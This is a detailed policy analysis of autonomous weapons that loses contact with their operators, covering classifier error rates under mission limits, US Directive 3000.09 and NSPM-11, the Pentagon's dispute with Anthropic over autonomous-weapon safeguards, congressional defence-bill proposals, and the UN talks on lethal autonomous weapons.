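Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) points out in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that once jamming cuts a drone's link, people can influence it only through the instructions they gave it before launch. He observes that the operators in the Zaporizhzhia attack selected "a target category, not a victim", which makes criminal intent hard to prove. A draft text from the UN talks covers human control before and during deployment, but he thinks it leaves a gap for weapons that nobody can observe.

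Others think human judgment before activation can be enough. Deveraux (2026), in a US Army War College monograph, wants the Pentagon to define human judgment across the whole engagement instead of fixating on what an operator can do after activation. Deptula, in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that responsible design and suitable control measures will let autonomous weapons comply with the law and even make the use of force more ethical. Whether he is right depends on how far such measures can compensate for a weak classifier's errors.

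In the farmland example, the software flagged 90 percent of missile launchers and 5 percent of harmless vehicles. Suppose a force loads that software onto a one-way drone that attacks the first vehicle the software flags, with no reviewer. The planners can limit where and when the drone searches and what it may attack.

| Limits | Vehicles in the search | Launchers flagged | Harmless vehicles flagged | Chance of attacking a harmless one |
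|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 launchers, 980 others | 18 | 49 | 73% |
| Area around known firing positions | 15 launchers, 150 others | 13.5 | 7.5 | 36% |
| The same area, during a night curfew | 15 launchers, 30 others | 13.5 | 1.5 | 10% |
| The same, with a stricter target class | 15 launchers, 30 others | 9 | 0.3 | 3% |

Confining the drone's search to a smaller area can exclude most of the harmless vehicles while keeping most of the launchers. Launchers then make up a larger share of the vehicles the drone encounters. The classifier is no more accurate, but it has fewer harmless vehicles to mistake for launchers. This works only if the planners know where the launchers are, and even a small area can contain a village.

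**Time of day.** A curfew clears most of the remaining traffic, and an attack at a petrol station would endanger fewer customers late at night. But cameras can perform worse in the dark. If darkness raised the false-alarm rate from 5 to 20 percent, the third row's chance of attacking a harmless vehicle would rise from 10 to 31 percent, and most of the curfew's benefit would be lost.

The last row limits the drone's target class to vehicles with a raised launch tube. This cuts false alarms to 1 percent, but the software then recognises only 60 percent of launchers. Only this row would satisfy a force that accepts at most one wrong strike in 20, but the drone would miss half the launchers that the unrestricted search would have flagged.

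The class of targets can also exclude people. Ukraine reportedly bans using AI to finish attacks on personnel, and dev.ua mentions reports from 2023 of Ukrainian drones that attacked vehicles on their own, but not infantry. Such a ban makes sense because soldiers can surrender or be too badly wounded to fight, and a small classifier trained to find soldiers may not detect either. The ban reduces this problem but doesn't solve it, because a vehicle may still have people inside who are trying to surrender.

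**Duration.** A time limit matters most when the intelligence is wrong, because a longer search then only gives the drone more chances to make a mistake. Suppose the launchers have already left, and the drone passes four harmless vehicles a minute with a 5 percent chance of mistaking each for a launcher. It has a 34 percent chance of attacking one of them within two minutes and an 87 percent chance within ten. The other limits also become less reliable over time, because the curfew ends and people move into the area.

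**Abort rules.** Planners have to decide what the drone does if it runs out of time, leaves its area or can't match the ground to its stored pictures. It usually can't return, because a drone in Terminator mode uses almost all its energy on the mission, according to the flight instructor Roman Svitan in Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets*. Aborting therefore usually means crashing, ideally in a field chosen beforehand and with the explosive disarmed. A rule that disarmed the Zaporizhzhia drone when it left its route might have saved three lives, though some warheads could still explode on impact.

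A rule can also stop the drone from attacking when the classifier's score is low. This works only if the scores are well calibrated, and the US Air Force's experimental recogniser had poorly calibrated scores.

What starts the search also matters. Svitan says the mode comes on when the drone loses its link, well beyond the launching side's own positions. That distance protects friendly troops, but the enemy's jamming determines where the search begins, which could be over a village. In Kokhanovskyy's account, the drones first flew to a designated part of the front, which is safer because planners can study a fixed area in advance.

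All these limits depend on what the planners know. The officers who attacked the school in Minab believed it was part of a military base. They could have confined the attack to a small area around it, chosen the hour and set a strict abort rule, and still saved no one. Someone watching the video from a piloted drone might have seen the playground.

### Open sea, open sky and the street

Ray Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, doubts that any of this would be enough in close combat on the ground. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is little to confuse a sensor. On a city street, a crouching child might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Soldiers infer the child's intent from behaviour and context, whereas software compares pixels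 with patterns it has learned. Ramos thinks more data and computing power won't close this gap.

His argument fits the arithmetic behind the limits, which made a weak classifier tolerable in farmland but mostly stop working in a city. Fighters there may live next door to civilians, so no area contains only one group. A stricter target class doesn't help much either, because a fighter without a visible weapon looks like a civilian.

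His boundary between ground and sky is less convincing. The British Tornado and Iran Air Flight 655 were both in the open sky, but the crews below could not reliably tell harmless aircraft from hostile ones. A shipping lane full of fishing boats may be a worse place for an autonomous weapon than a trench line that civilians left months ago.

Ramos also goes further than he needs to when he says that AI "structurally cannot" replace human judgment on the ground. CSIS says Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets to run on cheap chips. A much larger model could probably interpret a street scene better, but jamming would cut the drone off from the data centre running it. His objection is strong against the drones now flying in Ukraine, but it may weaken as better models fit on board.

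People misidentify targets too. In August 2009, 20 hours into a firefight, Ramos's radio intercepts, snipers and machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was in the same place. He authorised his men to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. He was wrong despite being well trained and having several sources of information, and he says AI able to flag contradictions between those sources might have changed the outcome. Heller (2023) objects that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally.

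But he learned of his mistake from a panicked radio call and immediately told his commander that he was responsible. A drone without a link can't receive such a call. Ten drones running the same software may also all make the same mistake before anyone knows about the first. A fair comparison would need error rates for soldiers and drones in the same kind of fighting, which neither Ramos nor Heller provides.

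The other reply to Ramos is that a force whose drones are being jammed may have no human-controlled alternative. If only one or two in ten piloted drones get through, insisting on a pilot can mean not attacking at all, or shelling the area with artillery that hits trucks and ambulances alike. This argument is serious in the case of Ukraine, which has far fewer soldiers than Russia.

Jamming doesn't justify every autonomous attack, however. A pilot can often lock a drone onto a target before jamming cuts the link. The drone can then navigate and home in on its own, while a person still chooses what to hit. Operators can also steer a drone through a long glass fibre, which jammers can't affect. Euromaidan Press reports that fibre-optic FPV drones are already flying around Kharkiv and that Russia is testing a fibre-optic Molniya. The case for letting a drone choose is therefore strongest for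 moving targets that are too far away for a cable and that no pilot can see before losing the signal. The petrol station attacked in Zaporizhzhia was a fixed target, so the planners had time to study it and its customers before launching.

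## United States policy: "appropriate levels of human judgment"

American policy does not forbid a drone that has no link to an operator while it searches for targets. Under Directive 3000.09, senior officials would have to approve the drone, and testers would have to show that it works as intended. Commanders would have to exercise "appropriate" judgment over its use, which they could do entirely before launch.

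Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*). The Pentagon reissued it in January 2023 with its core unchanged, according to the official announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered another update, and members of Congress began arguing about what had been a little-known procedural document.

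### What the directive covers

The Department of Defense applies the directive to armed systems from design to use in battle, whether or not the force is lethal. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator guides by hand. It probably would not cover a drone that a pilot steers through a fibre-optic cable all the way to the target. If software took over for the last kilometre, the directive would cover the drone as a semi-autonomous weapon.

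The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, so its rules on testing and display design didn't apply when Maven recommended the school in Minab as a target. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system, which would bring targeting software under the rules. That would fill a gap, but reviewers would have to decide where a kill chain ends. The false record at Minab, for example, was in an intelligence database that many other programs presumably also used.

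### Neither a ban nor a human in the loop

In June 2026 a Pentagon official told the Washington news site NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. NOTUS published the statement uncorrected in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The directive doesn't require a human operator in the loop, and it sets out how to get autonomous weapons approved.

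Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense at the time that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the annual defence bill, quotes Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that the directive requires broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control. For example, someone might study an area and decide to launch a weapon, which could then operate by itself.

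The official may have been describing what American forces do, not what the directive says. But what they do can change without a change in policy, so the statement is no assurance about future weapons.

### Limits, controls and tests

A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and an area that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get more input from an operator. A drone without a radio link can't get more input, so it has to end the attack. American policy therefore requires time limits and abort rules for such a drone, although the directive doesn't say how long the time or how large the area may be.

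The controls must show operators what they have to do and what the system will do by itself. A display that met this standard might have saved the F/A-18 pilot in 2003 by warning the Patriot director that "ready" launchers would fire.

The directive requires only operator-supervised weapons to let a person end an attack in progress. It also requires that operators have clear procedures for switching a weapon's functions on and off. It incorporates the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, one of which calls for the ability to deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. A drone without a communications link could presumably satisfy that principle only by deactivating itself.

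Testers must try each weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. When engineers change the software, they must test again to check that the safety features still work. The armed service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for new tests. This monitoring addresses the kind of failure that Maven's models had in the Philippines, but it works only if somebody notices the change, which is hard when a weapon sends back no video.

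### Who approves a weapon, and which weapons are exempt

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

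Before fielding, they have to verify that testers have assessed the weapon's reliability under realistic conditions, that its users have adequate training, that lawyers have reviewed it, and that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. A substantial change to its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures requires a new review. For example, a force with approval for a drone that hunts tanks in a desert would need a new review before using it to hunt trucks in a town.

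Weapons in four groups can skip the senior review:

| Exempt weapons | Example |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode | A homing missile that a pilot fires at a chosen aircraft |
| Supervised weapons that protect bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, from sudden or massed attacks by striking equipment | A ship's gun against incoming missiles |
| Supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels by striking equipment | A gun that guards a robot boat against drones |
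| Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force on equipment | A jammer that disables drones |

These weapons still need testing and legal review. The exemption for defensive weapons makes sense because a crew under missile attack may have no time to approve each shot. But a Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably qualify, even though the 2003 shootdowns revealed the danger to friendly aircraft. Limiting the exemption to weapons that strike equipment doesn't remove this danger, because fighter aircraft are equipment but have people inside.

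The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver doesn't cover the directive's testing rules.

Outsiders know very little about how the review works in practice. A Pentagon spokesperson wouldn't discuss it for any particular weapon, DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported. Congress has since obtained more information for itself. Basumallik and colleagues list three laws, under which the Pentagon must:

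- brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive
- report to them every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed
- notify them of any waiver within 30 days, in an unclassified document that gives the reason and expected duration.

### Reliability without a number

The directive makes fielding a weapon depend on demonstrated reliability but does not specify how reliable the weapon must be. Tests must meet a standard "consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement". Designers must reduce the probability and consequences of such engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the aims of the mission. Under the directive, this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. The under secretary for research must oversee "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability",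 but the directive does not state what those thresholds are.

In its 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States defended the word "appropriate" by arguing that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon, setting and function. The formal models support this. In one setting, a careful reviewer was worth having for all but the most accurate machines. On a ship under missile attack, such a reviewer was worth having only if the machine was usually wrong, so a rule requiring the same check in both settings would be wrong in at least one of them.

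A universal error limit would also be hard to write. The share of wrong flags depends heavily on the base rate, as the farmland and depot examples showed, so a manufacturer could meet almost any limit by testing where targets are plentiful.

But the Pentagon could set an error limit for each approval without setting a single limit for all weapons. The three officials could state, for example, that a drone may be wrong in at most one attack in 20 in a named kind of terrain. If the drone made no mistakes in 59 independent test attacks there, testers could be 95 percent confident that it met the limit. A limit of one in 100 would take 299 tests without a mistake. That many tests would be feasible for a cheap drone, though not for an expensive missile, and much of the testing could use simulations or sensors without explosives.

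With a stated number, people could later find out that an approval had been a mistake. "Acceptable levels" lets officials decide after an accident that the risk had been acceptable. The directive already requires the services to watch for changes, such as an enemy's new decoys, that could make any number obsolete.

Congress hasn't set numerical performance thresholds either. It left them to the Pentagon, which by law must write a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 2027 and assess its major AI systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems might have fewer users.

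### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). His AI strategy of the same date said that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people want from it.

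A military use of AI can be lawful even if the directive does not allow it. The directive is Pentagon policy, which the department can rewrite without a vote in Congress. A supplier that agrees to any lawful use therefore has no contractual protection if the department later loosens its rules on autonomous weapons.

Anthropic, whose model Claude was part of Maven, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. It argued that current models are too unreliable to select and attack targets without a person. In February and March the Pentagon took what Liang describes as unprecedented coercive actions against the company, including labelling it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the measures in court.

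The Pentagon holds that armed forces, not suppliers, are responsible for how they use software. The official who spoke to NOTUS said that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command. A practical argument for this position is that a commander can't safely plan a war around software that its maker might restrict partway through.

Anthropic bases its argument on the same standard as the directive. If a model is too unreliable, realistic tests should keep it out of weapons whether or not the supplier objects. The supplier's refusal therefore matters most if the tests are poor or if the Pentagon weakens the rules that require them. A developer may also know more than its customer about how a model fails, especially on inputs that the customer's testers did not think to try.

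But a developer usually knows less about the weapon and its surroundings, which largely determine how much damage an error does. A model that helps a ship choose among incoming missiles poses a different risk from one that picks out people in a city. A ban on both uses is simple to write into a contract, but the case for banning the second is much stronger.

Maven's published accuracy figures describe image recognition, so they don't settle whether language models are reliable. Anthropic's objection is about current models and should weaken if later ones do well in demanding tests, but the dispute over who decides would remain. A person can consistently believe both that today's models are unfit for fully autonomous weapons and that a private company shouldn't have the final say.

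### The order to rewrite the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. According to CSIS, the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. Yearly review is sensible for a technology that changes this fast. Republican senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that an AI policy could be out of date after six months.

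NSPM-11 requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines each term. A reliable system performs as required under given conditions, and a robust one maintains its performance in varied conditions, including ones its designers did not intend. A system is controllable if people can monitor what it does and take corrective action "as needed". A drone without a communications link would have trouble meeting that last definition if it applies during the attack.

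The memorandum doesn't mention human judgment. It mentions human oversight once, in a complaint that competitors show little regard for it. The new directive may still keep the standard, but the order doesn't require the Pentagon to do so.

Other parts of the memorandum turn the Pentagon's side of the Anthropic dispute into general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that forces depend on, or disable, degrade or materially change one without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. A supplier that has warned about its model's unreliability might now hesitate to do so again. That would undermine the memorandum's own goal of reliable AI, which depends on suppliers reporting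 faults.

On 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, sent Hegseth a letter containing six questions (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons and targeting software from causing friendly-fire deaths. He also asked whether enemies might trick hastily fielded weapons into killing civilians in countries that host American bases, so that those countries expel the forces. Other questions were whether allies know about autonomous weapons on or crossing their territory, and whether the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has its own staff for preventing civilian harm.

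Past failures give reason to ask about both friendly fire (the Patriot shootdowns) and staffing (the Minab strike). Gallego asked for answers by 26 June. In the week after he sent the letter, NOTUS reported that he had not yet received a reply.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. By early December the Pentagon had published no rewritten directive, so the 2023 version remains the only public text. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished a new version without releasing it. If it has changed the directive, the law requires it to brief the defence committees within 30 days, but it does not have to tell the public.

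### What the Senate and House proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee completed its draft of the fiscal year 2027 defence bill on 10 June. The committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but listed what a system must include. The table compares Liang's account of that list with the text of the 2023 directive.

| Subject | Senate committee's proposal | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
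| Supervision | Systems must allow human operators to supervise them | Not required for every autonomous weapon |
| Stopping an attack | A way to intervene or terminate, and fail-safes that enable manual control | The weapon ends the attack or seeks input if it can't keep within its limits |
| Monitoring | Adequate data for the people controlling the system | Clear feedback on the system's status |
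| Records | The data and logic behind target selection | Technology and data sources that staff can audit, but no explicit duty to record each selection |
| Incidents | A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | Data collection and monitoring after fielding, but no central repository |
| Senior review | Required by law | Required by Pentagon policy |

The duties on supervision and manual control could change policy the most. Taken literally, they would rule out a drone that attacks after losing its link, since nobody could supervise it or take over. But the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so it probably didn't intend such a ban. If the duties apply only while a link exists, they add little for the weapons that are hardest to control. Lawmakers would need to specify whether the duties still apply after the link is lost.

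Keeping records has a clearer benefit. Without the Aegis recordings, investigators would have had only the Vincennes crew's mistaken memory that Iran Air Flight 655 was descending. A one-way drone destroys its records when it explodes, but its operators could store the software version, the target class and the search area before launch.

The main weakness of accident inquiries is that they start only after a check has failed and people have died. An incident repository would help by recording near misses, which would show how often operators catch an error in time. But crews would have to report their own mistakes, which they are unlikely to do reliably if reports end careers. A House subcommittee also proposed a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, in a text published by the House Armed Services Committee.

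According to NOTUS, the Senate proposal would also forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", which would extend the standard beyond weapons to software such as Maven. The proposal wouldn't define how much judgment is appropriate, so staff who approved each target in 20 seconds could claim to comply.

The committee set a fixed rule for nuclear weapons, banning the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate one. It didn't adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well.

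One of the bills the committee drew on, Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), would make reliability easier for outsiders to judge. It would have the Pentagon's operational test office publish standards for testing AI in autonomous weapons, including benchmarks for reliability and for how well people and machines perform together. The second benchmark would fill a gap in the published results of the Air Force's planning trials.

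The test office may not have enough staff for the work. Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, while the Senate text would make it responsible for ensuring that weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt. With less money and more duties, the office would probably carry out some tests only as a formality.

The House bill is shorter and defers more to the Pentagon. It tells the department to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but is less specific about what the update should contain. Horowitz told NOTUS that he wasn't very worried about a new directive because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He still thought it would be useful for Congress to write into law that people are central to decisions about force. A law would be harder to change than a directive, which is an advantage for a basic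 principle but a drawback for technical details.

Neither bill has become law, so the Senate committee's June list doesn't bind the Pentagon, and a compromise with the House could drop parts of it. The House passed its version on 22 July, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text on 8 December. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the House and Senate had both released versions that day.

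### The case for fielding weapons faster

NSPM-11 blames earlier administrations for bureaucracy that slowed the military's adoption of AI while competitors developed their own. Delay does cause deaths. If a new defence against drones would save five soldiers a month, another six months of testing would lead to 30 deaths, and would be worthwhile only if it prevented more than 30 deaths from faults in the weapon. An army under daily attack should accept less testing than an army at peace, and Ukraine's experience shows how quickly jamming can make a piloted weapon ineffective.

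Early use can also reveal faults that tests miss, because no test range reproduces everything an enemy will try. A cheap drone that engineers improve every month may soon be more reliable than one that spent two years in trials. This works only if someone records the failures and reports them to the engineers, so the proposed incident repository would help those who want faster fielding as much as those who want more caution.

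The Pentagon is already reorganising to move faster. In September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, and a memo of 30 November aims for it to reach its first operational capability by 1 October 2027, three months before the deadline for assessing the Pentagon's major AI systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command's mission includes building cheap uncrewed systems rapidly and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy weapons with cheaper ones. The memo says Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation.

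*Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that another memo, in November, was meant to shorten the approval process for weapons that shoot down drones. The argument for speed is strongest for these weapons, since the alternative is often to let the drone hit. But many of them are already exempt from the directive's senior review because they protect bases or crewed vehicles under an operator's supervision. Offensive weapons that aren't exempt can get a waiver in an emergency. Loosening the review would therefore make the most difference for offensive autonomous weapons in cases that aren't urgent enough for a waiver.

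The review may have held back useful weapons of that kind. The Pentagon could support the claim by publishing how many weapons it has reviewed, how long each review took and how many it rejected, without naming the weapons. If most reviews took a few weeks, speeding them up would gain little. If they took years, the department could hire more reviewers and testers before lowering the standard.

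## International standards and the United Nations talks

American policy binds only American forces, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. Other governments and alliances have their own standards. Since 2014, countries have also discussed common rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

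Nearly all these texts call for human judgment, control, involvement or oversight, and these terms are hard to tell apart until someone applies them to a weapon. For example, a drone might have lost its radio link and have ten minutes to search farmland for missile launchers, with nobody able to see its video or call it back. Directive 3000.09 would let US forces use such a drone, subject to the directive's rules on testing, approval and limits.

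### The same drone under other standards

The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, quotes the British and NATO standards. British policy commits the country to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement", and JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 rulebook on AI, calls for "appropriate human oversight". Neither phrase explicitly requires human involvement during the attack. A British commander who chose the area, the hour and the class of target could argue that jamming made any further involvement impossible. A critic could reply that people can't have meaningful control over a drone they can't see.

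NATO's 2021 AI principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Under a separate principle on reliability, forces should test AI for well-defined uses, so a drone tested on farmland would need new tests before it searched a town. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in 2023, and dozens of states have endorsed it. The declaration also calls for training, appropriate care and testing for defined uses, but it is voluntary.

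The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would forbid much more. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people, because such weapons could easily hit civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It would also ban weapons whose effects their users can't anticipate and limit. Other autonomous weapons could attack only things that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and missile launchers. This rule would exclude a bus, which may carry troops one day and commuters the next. It would also exclude propane tanks, the reported type of target in the Zaporizhzhia attack.

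At the opposite extreme, a 2022 Chinese paper listed five features of unacceptable weapons: they are lethal, act without human control for their entire task, can't be stopped once started, kill regardless of the conditions or target, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, the ban would cover almost no weapons that an army would want.

| Standard | Could a force launch the drone? |
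|---|---|
| UK policy | Yes, if planning before launch counts as involvement |
| NATO principles | Yes, if tests cover this use |
| Political Declaration | Yes, with testing and training, which are voluntary |
| Red Cross proposal | Yes, against launchers in a tightly limited area, but never against people |
| China's 2022 proposal | Yes, if a weapon needs all five features to be unacceptable |
| UN draft of December 2025 | Yes, within set limits and if it can disarm itself |

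### What the UN draft asks for

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) worked from 2024 to 2026 on a draft that its chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The December 2025 version, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention.

Just before the group adopted its final report in September 2026, in den Bosch defined the limits of this category in much the same way as the American directive, according to a United Nations transcript. A weapon falls outside the category if people identified the particular group of targets themselves, and inside it if the weapon picks targets from a class such as "launchers".

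He also said that what matters is "what a system is capable of doing". Read literally, this would make a drone with a search mode count as autonomous even on a mission where a pilot picks the target. The American classification depends more on how a force operates the weapon, so the same drone could count as semi-autonomous under it.

Before a state uses a weapon, the December draft asks it to review whether the weapon is lawful, test it in realistic simulations, and train commanders and operators in what it can and can't do. If engineers make changes that significantly affect how the weapon selects targets, the state should review it again.

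For the attack itself, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks the weapon can make by itself. It should operate within a defined perimeter and attack only "military objects". It must not be able to change its mission significantly, including by learning, without a person's involvement. People should be able to deactivate it in time "and/or" it should be able to destroy or neutralise itself. The jammed drone can comply only because of that "and/or", since nobody can contact it but it could disarm itself after ten minutes.

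These are much the same limits that made a weak classifier tolerable in the farmland example, and they are the most useful part of the draft. But the draft gives no figures, so a state could set a duration of ten minutes or ten days. Each one-way drone attacks only once, so limiting the number of attacks also does little to restrict these drones unless the limit applies to the whole operation. Otherwise, a force could launch 100 of them with the same fault.

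Under the draft, states "should" take most of these measures. Its outright prohibitions mostly restate existing law, such as the bans on attacking civilians and on inherently indiscriminate weapons. In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the March session, the campaign Stop Killer Robots asked delegates to delete a phrase that separated the measures on testing, training and bias from states' legal obligations.

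### Automation bias and false assurance

The December draft addresses automation bias in one line, which calls for states to take measures to "prevent and mitigate" it as much as possible. It doesn't specify the measures. Laboratory experiments suggest some options, such as showing operators the underlying information instead of a finished recommendation.

The line also covers the jammed drone, where it is least needed, because nobody watches the drone during its search and so no operator can defer to it. Its planners might still trust its test results too much. Automation bias is a bigger danger with software such as Maven, but the draft doesn't cover such software because a person makes the final selection.

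Lauren Kahn, who led the study of West Point cadets, argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025) that requiring a human in the loop can make matters worse, because it creates a false sense of security and can overload people already under stress. She gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, whom the US Navy tells to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from a carrier. The pilot is still responsible for the aircraft, but the flight computer does the job better, and a pilot who tries to correct it is more likely to crash.

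The example shows that responsibility doesn't require manual control, but it applies less well to targeting. Navy crews have made a huge number of very similar catapult launches and know within seconds whether each one worked. Targets vary much more, enemies disguise them, and an analyst may never learn that a strike hit the wrong vehicle.

The draft avoids Kahn's objection by not requiring a human in the loop. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", along with training and displays that people can understand. This is sensible, but it could create another kind of false assurance, because a planner who approved the same standard search area for every mission might satisfy the wording while exercising very little judgment. The draft calls for states to test their weapons, but not to measure how many errors their planners and operators catch.

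### Who verifies a target that the drone finds?

The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, In den Bosch asked delegations whether people must always supervise a weapon while it selects and engages targets, or can sometimes exercise control beforehand. The jammed drone is lawful only if control exercised beforehand can be enough.

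In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, a law professor at the University of Exeter, divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, judging how reliable it is, deciding whether a kind of object is a lawful target, and confirming that the particular object about to be hit is of that kind. Planners can decide before launch that missile launchers are lawful targets, but they can't confirm that a shape the drone finds eight minutes later is a launcher, so the drone has to do that.

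According to Sari, the ICRC wants users to satisfy themselves at launch that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful. He objects that at that point there is no specific target to verify. If these assessments could be made only by people and only before launch, every weapon that selects its own targets would be illegal, and the ICRC itself doesn't propose going that far.

Sari sees three ways to comply after launch:

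- The weapon can return the decision to a person, which a drone without a link can't do.
- It can make the legal assessment itself, but weighing civilian harm against military advantage is beyond current systems.
- It can break off whenever an attack might harm civilians or their property.

The jammed drone would have to break off its attack, but it can do that only if it detects the civilians. Software that mistakes one in 20 harmless vehicles for a launcher may also miss a farmhouse behind the vehicle. When the classifier is weak, the ICRC's limits on place and type of target are safer than relying on the drone to break off, because planners can keep it away from farmhouses it wouldn't detect.

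### How reliability left the text

Sari also argues that a force may delegate verification to a weapon only if the operator can anticipate how the weapon will perform and account for what it did. According to the ICRC, the July 2026 draft similarly required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable", and called for them to be traceable and explainable.

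The final report contains none of those four requirements. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) says that states including Russia and the United States insisted on changes that weakened the text and removed references to ethics and to the design and development of weapons. Human Rights Watch doesn't list the limits on targets, time and area among the deletions.

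凤凰网's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Washington Post investigation, reports that the United States and Russia weakened safety provisions in UN talks on controlling AI weapons. On the last day, the talks continued behind closed doors with the UN's cameras off. The two countries each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations couldn't keep up with the changes.

IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing the same investigation, says the two countries also forced out a requirement for people to review targets that AI had selected. Taken literally, that requirement would have banned the jammed drone, but the draft may have been less strict than that. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement from earlier that week, describes a chain of command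 in which a human can assess whether the weapon's use complies with the law, which a commander could arguably do before launch.

There was a legal argument for removing the word "reliable". The day before the report's adoption, in den Bosch acknowledged that some delegations didn't regard these requirements as agreed terms in the law of war (transcript, United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). "Adequately reliable" is also vague enough for any state to claim that its weapons qualify. Still, keeping the word would have let later negotiators define it with a number. The United States helped remove it from the UN text, although its own published policy, Directive 3000.09, already requires its weapons to have demonstrated reliability.

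None of these standards links the amount of human control to a measured error rate. NATO and the Political Declaration treat testing and human judgment as separate duties. The phrase "context-appropriate" allows such a link, since a weapon's error rate is part of the context, but does not require one.

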